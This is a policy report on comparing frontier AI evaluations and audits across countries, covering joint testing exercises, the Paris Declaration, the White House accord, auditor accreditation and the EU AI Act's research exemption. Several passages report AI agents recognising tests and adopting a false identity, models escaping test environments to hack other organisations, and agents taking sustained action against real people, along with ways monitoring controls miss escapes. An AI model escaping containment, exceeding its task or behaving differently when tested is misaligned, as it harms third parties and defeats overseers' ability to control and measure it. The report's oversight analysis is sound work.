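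Some disagreements came from differences between national laws. One request tested whether a model would help somebody infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was harmless there. Two countries can therefore agree on what a model wrote and still have good reason to grade it differently. This is less likely with a test of whether a model can break into a computer.

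The third exercise tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one model behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of the fraud and data-leak tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 per cent. The two automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

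For the hacking tasks, the British and Australian teams and the EU's AI Office each varied different settings, to compare the settings rather than the institutes. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the AI Office's part. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, although instructions had mattered a good deal in the first exercise's reading test. Governments therefore cannot apply a standard correction for differences in method. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

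The accounts of this exercise also differ on which model did worse when testers made its output more random. Seah and colleagues write that "Model E" did worse and "Model F" was unaffected, while UK AISI reports the opposite. Unless the error is in the full report, a foreign regulator that had only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was affected.

The largest gap between institutes' results came from the exercise by South Korea and Singapore. Both ran the same 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models. In one, an agent had to help a new employee settle in without passing on a colleague's private information. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best model did everything correctly and safely in 39.4 per cent of Singapore's runs and 8.2 per cent of South Korea's, and attributes the difference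 to the set-up and the software around the model.

The South Korean and Singaporean institutes deliberately built separate test environments to see whether this affected the findings (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). Both used a second model to play the user. In South Korea's version, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question, while Singapore's software passed messages between the two automatically.

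Both countries ranked the three models in the same order. Their results were also much closer when they counted individual safety criteria instead of flawless runs. The best model met 84 per cent of the criteria in Singapore and 79 per cent in South Korea. The matching ranking helps a buyer who wants to know which model is safer, but it helps a regulator less, because a risk threshold depends on the score itself.

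### What the Network has agreed on

In July 2026 the Network published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives outside evaluators advice on several points that had caused trouble in the exercises:

- Scoring: use the same criteria and graders for every model, and check automated graders against human judgement on a sample of answers.
- Elicitation: refine prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another. As a starting point, use 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for refinement and keep 20 to 30 per cent for the final test.
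- Records: keep full transcripts, and note the model version, the company running it, the code, the settings and whether safeguards were switched on.
- Uncertainty: try each task several times and report a margin of error.

The document advises evaluators to fix their prompts when they want to compare how models respond to a particular prompt, and to adapt them to each model when they want to find out what it can do. This is sensible advice, but because it doesn't call for everyone to use the same prompts, two institutes can both follow it and get different scores.

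The document is also narrow in scope, covering only existing tests that are graded automatically, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, trials of whether a model helps people do something, and studies of how a model tends to behave. Governments would rely on these excluded tests to judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The document also does not cover how to interpret results, so it offers no pass marks.

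The document does not settle which steps an evaluator with little money can skip, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that members and companies had not agreed on how flexible a common report template should be or what information evaluators should share. After the July meeting in Seoul, the members planned to work on further guidance, particularly for agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

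### What makes a measurement transferable

A water company in Kenya can use a Japanese laboratory's measurement of lead in drinking water. Both know what micrograms of lead per litre means. The laboratory follows a validated method, estimates its margin of error, checks its equipment against samples with a known lead content, and compares its results with those of other laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, has requirements on all of these points. Frontier model evaluations meet some of these requirements better than others.

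A capability score has no natural unit, so testers have to say exactly what they counted. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts at each hacking task. If testers average over all attempts, it scores 30 per cent. If they allow five attempts per task and count any success, it scores about 83 per cent, because the chance of five independent failures is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Both scores are correct, but readers need to know the number of attempts to compare them.

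Chemical regulators have common test guidelines, but if AI institutes all used the same fixed prompt, they could underestimate a model that responds better to a different one. They could instead agree on how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, including the tools, the amount of computing and the number of practice tasks. They would have to revise that agreement for new models. In the third exercise, doubling the limit on the text a model could process per task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. But UK AISI warns that a low limit could hide what more capable models can do.

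The model may also vary. Companies that host a model sometimes limit how much text it can handle or compress it to save money, so two hosts can offer noticeably different versions under the same name. The Network's best-practice document advises evaluators to compare a few early results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

In the first exercise's reading test, the British institute reported a margin of error of 0.4 points and the American institute 0.3, but their scores differed by more than nine points. These margins show how much a score might change if the same team repeated the test in the same way. They don't include the effect of another team's choices, which matters more to a foreign regulator. Institutes could estimate that effect by reporting a range of scores across different prompts, as the three teams in the first exercise discussed.

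An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep unchanged, could serve as a reference. Before testing a new model, an institute would show that it could reproduce the agreed score for the reference model. This would catch errors like Singapore's in the first exercise, but it wouldn't show that the institute could bring out the full ability of a much stronger model.

A reference set of tasks is harder to maintain, because developers may train models on it, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of unfamiliar tasks but has memorised the answers to 20 tasks in a set of 100. It gets those 20 right and solves 32 of the other 80, so it scores 52 per cent instead of 40. Keeping tasks secret reduces this risk but also stops other countries from checking them.

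The Network's exercises are a start, and the first led directly to a correction. To make them resemble the comparisons that ordinary laboratories take part in, the institutes would have to run them regularly, use the kinds of test that governments rely on, and publish how far each institute's result was from the others.

Even if a laboratory did all of this, a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, whereas a water sample contains the same amount of lead whoever tests it. During the third exercise, one agent created a false identity and described the task as an exercise. Reviewers of the English transcripts found at least seven cases in which agents seemed to recognise a simulation. Evaluators can search for such remarks, but the Network's best-practice document cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Nobody yet has a settled way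 to measure how often this happens. If one institute's test looks more artificial than another's, their scores could differ for this reason alone.

### Two institutes and one danger line

Suppose institutes in Ottawa and Tokyo test the same model's ability to break into computer networks. Both governments have decided that a model needs extra safeguards if it completes at least 50 per cent of such tasks. Each institute draws 100 tasks at random from the same large pool. Ottawa uses a standard prompt, and the model completes 42. Tokyo spends three weeks improving its prompts and tools on separate practice tasks, and the model completes 58.

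The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary by chance, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of tasks. For Ottawa that is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and Tokyo's is the same. The standard error of the gap is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The 16-point gap is 2.3 times its standard error. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2 times in 100.

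Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although neither score is far from the danger line of 50. The 95 per cent range is about 32 to 52 for Ottawa and 48 to 68 for Tokyo, so both ranges include 50. Using 400 tasks each would halve the standard errors. If the scores stayed at 42 and 58, the two institutes would still reach opposite verdicts, but with more confidence.

Ottawa could look for the cause of the gap by rerunning its own 100 tasks with Tokyo's prompts and tools. A score near 58 would suggest that the difference in elicitation caused it. If the score stayed near 42, the teams should check whether they used the same model version and scoring rules, and whether Ottawa's tasks were harder.

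If elicitation explains the gap, Tokyo's result should count for more. The danger line is about what a skilled user can get the model to do, and a criminal group could also spend three weeks improving its prompts. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that has it may still fail a weak test. Governments could therefore accept a foreign finding that a model is above the line more readily than one that it is below.

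They would still need to read the transcripts, because models sometimes find the answers online or in files that testers left behind. A safety margin like the one the EU's Code of Practice requires would also help. If both governments had acted at 40 per cent instead of 50, Ottawa's weaker test would have led to the same decision as Tokyo's.

### Who may test a model before release

Ottawa and Tokyo might not be able to test the model before its release. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access to models, but many institutes depend on developers' consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and similar arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. An institute without such agreements has to wait for the release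 or rely on someone else's results.

Membership in the Network does not solve this. In the second exercise, Kenya's team judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but worked from results that Singapore had produced. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, finds no record that the team had direct access to the models. It concludes that the arrangement did not meet a proposed standard for outside evaluations on either independent access or freedom of analysis. Both models were open-weight, so a developer's refusal was not the obstacle, and computing power and staff may matter as much as permission.

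In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, EO 14409, that sets up voluntary government testing of frontier models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A small group of national security officials creates a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach the classified threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
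3. The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The NSA's director both sets the standards and decides which models meet them, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. The federation proposes that independent, government-funded research centres check the evaluation standards. Their staff already work with classified material and don't depend on AI developers for money. That could make the results more reliable, but it would not make them easier to use abroad. A foreign government that can't see the tasks or the threshold would learn only that the United States considered a model capable enough to examine. If the NSA did not list a model, an ally could not tell whether the model had scored far below the threshold or just missed it.

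### What institutes can tell each other

Full records of biological weapons tests can be dangerous in themselves. Criminals could also use a successful method of getting past a model's safeguards, and published hacking tasks could leak into training data. Canada's institute therefore recommends what UK AISI calls "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and the details of successful attacks.

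In the Ottawa and Tokyo example, a summary of this kind would show that Tokyo had spent three weeks on elicitation and Ottawa had not, but it would not let Ottawa repeat the test with Tokyo's tools. For that, the institutes would need an agreement on handling each other's secrets, and perhaps staff with security clearances.

Evaluators also sometimes do not disclose which model produced which result. The reports on the third exercise and on the one between South Korea and Singapore identify the models only by letters, and the second exercise's report names its two models without saying which result belongs to which. Anonymity is reasonable when the purpose is to improve methods, and it may make companies more willing to take part, but a regulator cannot base a decision about a particular model on an anonymous score.

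### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine countries and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that promises more common ground. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only four of the Network's ten members signed. The United States, the EU, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

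The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common technical standards, tools and methods would support the framework, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories also recognise that the Network can help make methods and results more comparable.

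They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that "could encompass" testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and results. Developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves them a lot of room to refuse.

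The declaration sets no deadline, does not specify who will run or fund the repository, and does not commit any government to accept another's results. But it refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which would let a government recognise a standard written elsewhere.

The repository will be least useful for the risks that the declaration emphasises, because findings about weapons and cyberattacks are often sensitive. Test tasks in a public collection would also end up in training data, so the signatories would need to keep the tasks for real evaluations out of the collection. They could still publish practice tasks, scoring rules and reference scores for open-weight models. An institute in Sierra Leone could then check its methods against Britain's without seeing any secret tasks or asking a developer for access.

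## Who may audit a frontier developer, and who checks the auditor?

In the Paris Declaration, developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators but did not say who counts as qualified or independent. Six weeks earlier, six American companies had promised the White House that outside auditors would check their safety controls, also without saying who would qualify.

### The White House accord

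On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any company from outside the United States.

Each company promised four layers of control, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

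1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

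The promise about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models got beyond their test environments.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered.

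The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the deadlines that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The White House's list of companies now names SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI.

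Each company will therefore hire its auditor up to a month before it has minimum standards to audit against. The government's view of the risks may come even later. In October the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and its 120-day working period runs until about 12 February, going by the start date in Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. An experienced auditor could use the extra weeks to point out gaps in a company's draft standards, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work.

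### What the accord leaves undefined

The external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. Suppose a developer's software raises an alert whenever a model under test tries to reach the internet, and company policy gives staff a week to review each alert. If staff always meet that deadline, the auditor can report that the control works, even though a model could do a great deal of damage in a week.

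The December statement makes the auditor's task less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes it as saying that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is a different job from checking whether the company monitors it properly, and a firm that does both is again reviewing its own work. The "critical areas" that the controls must cover are also undefined, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

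The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer that signs it to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. If it cannot find one, it must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must notify the AI Office. It must also treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

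Under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and secure ways of handling information, but not a licence or accreditation. The Code is less demanding about audits of the company itself. It relies mainly on the developer's internal auditors and calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate".

Illinois is the only American state that requires a developer to hire an outside auditor, through an annual independent audit. California requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer could comply with the disclosure rule by reporting that they had little involvement.

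Congress could change this. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation of its models will produce meaningful oversight.

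The most detailed conditions come from evaluators. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside organisations to work inside their companies, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run or work for organisations that would do the evaluating, so they also have a stake in the outcome.

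| | White House accord | Code of Practice | Evaluators' open letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | None stated | Expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, secure handling of information | Deep technical expertise, with several organisations covering different risks |
| Independence | Required but not defined | Required, without accreditation | No ownership by developers, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on findings |
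| Scope | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Tests of the model for systemic risks | Models, serious incidents and the company's practices |
| Access | Not stated | Adequate access, information and time | The same as highly privileged employees have, apart from customers' data |
| Who sees the findings | A committee of the board | The AI Office, where confidentiality allows | The public, after a time-limited process of redaction |

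The open letter's signatories also want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding even if their findings displease the developer. They do not object to developers paying for evaluations. The accord does not rule this out either, and it lets each company choose its own auditor. In the Gujarat experiment, however, auditors reported more honestly under a system that assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund.

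### Testing the model and auditing the company

The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two professions with different skills. Technical evaluators, such as METR, test whether a model can break into a network, help somebody make a weapon or get past the software that monitors it. Assurance firms, which include accountants and security auditors, examine how a company works by reading its policies, interviewing its staff and checking samples of its records.

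Suppose a developer's system for monitoring its agents raised 5,000 alerts last year, and its policy requires a person to review every alert within 24 hours. An assurance firm picks 60 alerts at random and finds that staff reviewed all of them on time. If staff had missed the deadline for 5 per cent of all alerts, the chance of a perfect sample would have been 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. The firm can therefore be fairly confident that staff missed the deadline for fewer than one alert in 20.

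A sample tells an auditor much less about rare failures than about common ones. If staff missed one alert in 1,000, a sample of 60 alerts would still contain no misses about 94 per cent of the time. That hardly matters for late invoices, but one missed alert could be about a model copying itself to an outside server. For controls like this, an auditor would have to check every record of the most serious kind.

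The firm's sample also leaves out events that never raised an alert. A technical evaluator could investigate those by staging 100 escape attempts. If the system catches 70, the developer knows that the system misses a lot, however promptly staff read the alerts. But an evaluator who spends two weeks with the model won't learn whether anybody was reading the alerts in August, or whether a manager overruled the safety team before the last release.

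An assurance firm is also better able to confirm that the developer gave the evaluator the right model, because it can compare the version in the test report with the company's release records. Without that check, a foreign regulator might have a sound evaluation of a model that the developer never sold.

Both professions can miss deliberate deception. PIP's certifier never looked at the business records that might have exposed the fraud. The access demanded in the open letter, equal to that of senior employees and including private conversations with staff, would make it harder for a developer to hide things. It would also let outsiders see some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so developers will reasonably want to limit how many people have it.

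Some organisations are already trying to combine the two kinds of work. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the company AIUC have announced a joint service. It pairs SOC 2, a widely used examination of a company's security and related controls, with certification to a standard for AI agents that involves retesting them every quarter. A frontier developer would still need an evaluator who can test for dangerous capabilities and an auditor whose work covers models the developer uses only internally.

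### How much assurance an audit gives

Accountants already distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that a company's claims are fairly presented. For limited assurance, they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest the claims are wrong. One type of SOC 2 examination covers whether controls are well designed on a particular date, and the other covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The accord's wording points to the second type, because an auditor can't tell from one day's evidence whether controls are operating as intended.

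None of these levels was designed for a company whose product might try to deceive its examiners. Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and signed the open letter, and a group of colleagues have proposed four levels for frontier AI, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception.

Audit levels could help governments use audits from abroad. A ministry might accept a basic audit for a model that barely counts as frontier but require a much deeper one for the most capable models. However, governments cut back their recognition of higher-level Common Criteria evaluations of IT products, and AI audit levels would have a similar weakness if auditors at the same level used different methods.

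The open letter's signatories point to a more modest tool, the AEF-1 standard, which sets terms for an evaluation. They report early adoption by METR, the research nonprofit Transluce, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Such terms could let a reader abroad see quickly whether the developer was able to suppress a finding or restrict access, though they don't ensure that the evaluator is competent.

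### Should auditors need accreditation?

Desai (2026), making the auditors' case in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both keep the promise in the accord even if one hired a demanding assessor and the other an easy one. Customers and regulators could not tell which developer had the demanding assessor. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent reviews of each assessor's work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Assurance firms have spent decades developing such rules for financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy.

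Schellman, the firm Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain business if governments or customers required such assurance. It also certified Anthropic's AI management system. Under the open letter's conditions, that relationship might count against Schellman as an embedded evaluator of Anthropic if certification qualifies as "other significant commercial business".

The argument for accreditation is still good. Any firm can call itself independent, and an outsider who sees only its final report cannot check whether it is. An accreditor can watch the firm's staff at work, read its files and revoke its accreditation. It can also compare the firm's audits across clients and notice, for example, that the firm has never found a serious problem.

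Accreditors can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess firms that audit AI management systems, but they have no equivalent standard for firms that test models for dangerous capabilities. If a government made accreditation compulsory in 2027, developers would find many firms accredited to inspect their procedures, but perhaps none accredited to test their models for those capabilities.

Those tests also depend on a small number of people, many of them in nonprofits or government institutes. A formal process that takes a year and a lot of paperwork would burden a team of 20 researchers more than a global audit firm. It might also lock in a test that newer models had already made obsolete. A rule that evaluators need no licence, like the one in Anthropic's draft, is therefore easier to defend than it first appears.

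But with no entry requirement, a developer can hire whoever it expects to be easiest to please. Governments could avoid both problems by treating independence and technical skill separately. Rules on ownership, fees, conflicts of interest and the right to publish do not depend on any test method, so they could apply to every auditor and evaluator immediately. For technical skill, a government could approve evaluators for one kind of risk at a time and for a limited period, based on their past work and their ability to reproduce a known result on a reference model. It could require accreditation once a method had settled. The Code's definition of a qualified evaluator is close to this, except that the developer is the first to judge who meets it.

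Desai is also concerned that smaller developers may be unable to afford an assurance process designed for the largest companies. The problem would be worse across borders if each country approved only its own auditors, because a small developer would have to pay for the same audit several times.

### The plan for an industry standards body

Someone would have to run such a system of approval. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an American organisation test the most powerful models before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry because the body would need to attract top technical staff and pay for large amounts of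 computing.

The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. An AI version could solve some of the accord's problems by collecting fees from every developer and assigning the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator depended on pleasing a particular client. It could also repeat some tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

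FINRA's authority, however, comes from American law. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. If an AI body had no law behind it, a developer that disliked a result could leave, and no public authority would have the power to stop the members from weakening their own rules.

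Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Cohere competes with these companies, but his complaint has merit because the largest developers could set requirements that only they can afford, or focus on dangers that their own products already handle well.

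A foreign government would have a similar worry, since three American companies would be deciding how to test models sold to its citizens. If only Americans could join the body, its standards would also be unlikely to count as international under the WTO's TBT Agreement. Adding seats for foreign developers would help a little, but adding them for foreign regulators and people without ties to the industry would help more.

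The accord already gives the companies a smaller role of this kind. They have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and Faisal reports that the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. So the companies that hire the auditors are also writing many of the standards the auditors will check them against.

### What a foreign regulator would need

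Suppose that in the summer of 2027 an American developer offers South Korea's science ministry an auditor's report as evidence that it manages its risks properly. Before relying on it, the ministry would need to know at least the following:

- Who did the work: the auditor's experience with each risk, and any other business it does with the developer.
- What the auditor used as a yardstick: the developer's own standards, a published standard or a legal requirement.
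- What the work covered: which models and teams, over what period, and whether it included models that the developer uses only internally.
- What the auditor could see: the access it had, and anything it asked for and did not get.
- What it found: the full findings and the developer's response, along with the final opinion.
- What has changed since: whether the developer has updated the model or the auditor has withdrawn its opinion.

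The accord guarantees none of this. The auditor reports to the board, so the ministry would see only what the developer chose to show it. If a developer hired three evaluators and passed on only the most favourable report, that report could be entirely accurate and still mislead the ministry. A public register of audits and evaluations, with an entry made before each one begins, would make missing reports visible.

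The ministry would also want someone to oversee the auditor. After large accounting scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board also inspects foreign audit firms whose clients sell shares in the United States. China blocked inspections of its firms for years, and gave way in 2022 after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. A country with a smaller market could not count on such a threat working.

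No equivalent board exists for AI auditors. Until one does, a foreign regulator can most safely rely on the parts of a report that it can check itself, such as test results detailed enough for it to repeat a sample of the tests. It could also ask to contact the auditor directly. Developers could allow this in the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December by naming the foreign regulators that may receive the full report and question the auditor. Only the developer and the auditor would need to agree, unless the report contained information that the American government restricts.

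## Do these tools reach models before sale, after updates and once weights are public?

Conformity assessment was developed for finished products. A manufacturer settles the design of a kettle, a laboratory tests a sample, and the factory makes thousands of identical copies. If a batch is dangerous, the authorities know who made it and can order a recall. A frontier model, by contrast, can do harm before anyone buys it, and its developer can change it every few months. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and alter it.

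### Internal use, training and testing

Developers use their own models before selling them, and may never sell some of them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it publicly (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Companies can use such models for ordinary office work, for security reviews or to help build the next model. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), staff could misuse a model at this stage, thieves could steal it, or it could take harmful actions on its own.

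The escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened at this stage. Government testers have had trouble too. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which agents with internet access went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its evaluations. It had resumed most of the paused tests by October. Governments that require more capability evaluations will create more places where this can happen, so anyone who accredits a testing laboratory should check both how it contains models and how well it measures them.

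Before a model goes on sale, there is no product to certify, but an audit of the developer's management process can still help if it includes the teams that train and test models. California's SB 53 also covers internal use of models. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of the risk from that use, normally every three months.

In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that progress had outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge during development. The institute wants to work out good technical practice with developers first, which it expects could later inform formal standards, and is not asking for the practices to become compulsory. This order makes sense, since a committee can't standardise a containment method that nobody has shown to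 work. But in the meantime, foreign regulators can't enforce a voluntary practice. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in Britain's rules.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a developer placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes this as a structural gap. If a developer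 never plans to release a model, its duties to evaluate the model, secure it and report serious incidents may never begin.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Its AI Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

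According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission then asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had announced no finding against either.

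Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports two views on whether the EU AI Act covers an agent that escapes during development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agent hacked, operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions about the planned investigations.

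The comparison with a virus is a good argument for giving the Commission this power, but a weaker argument that the Commission already has it. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to others, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers has not been supplied to anyone. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials outside the laboratory and fits an accidental escape poorly.

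The Commission has a better argument if the developer later releases the model. Pistillo separates whether the Act covers a model from what a developer must do before releasing a model that it covers. Under the Code of Practice, developers should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it reaches the market. The Commission could therefore ask whether the developer of a released model had properly managed the risks of testing it. People familiar with the case similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would not apply to a model that the company never releases.

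Ordinary internal use may fall under the Act even if testing doesn't. Pistillo starts from the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under one of the recitals, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. So the Act arguably applies if a developer's staff in Dublin use an unreleased model as a coding assistant, though this argument probably fails if only staff in San Francisco use it.

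The same recital makes an exception for models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) points out that research aimed at a product does not meet this "sole purpose" condition, which would put much of a commercial developer's work outside the exemption.

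Until a court or new legislation settles these questions, regulators in South Korea or California should not assume that a developer's EU documentation covers anything that happened before release.

### Standards take years and models take months

ISO normally allows up to three years to develop a standard and reviews a published one at least every five years. European standards take an average of six years to develop. EN 18286, the quality management standard for high-risk AI, was comparatively quick. The Commission cited it in October 2026, 41 months after requesting standards for the AI Act in May 2023.

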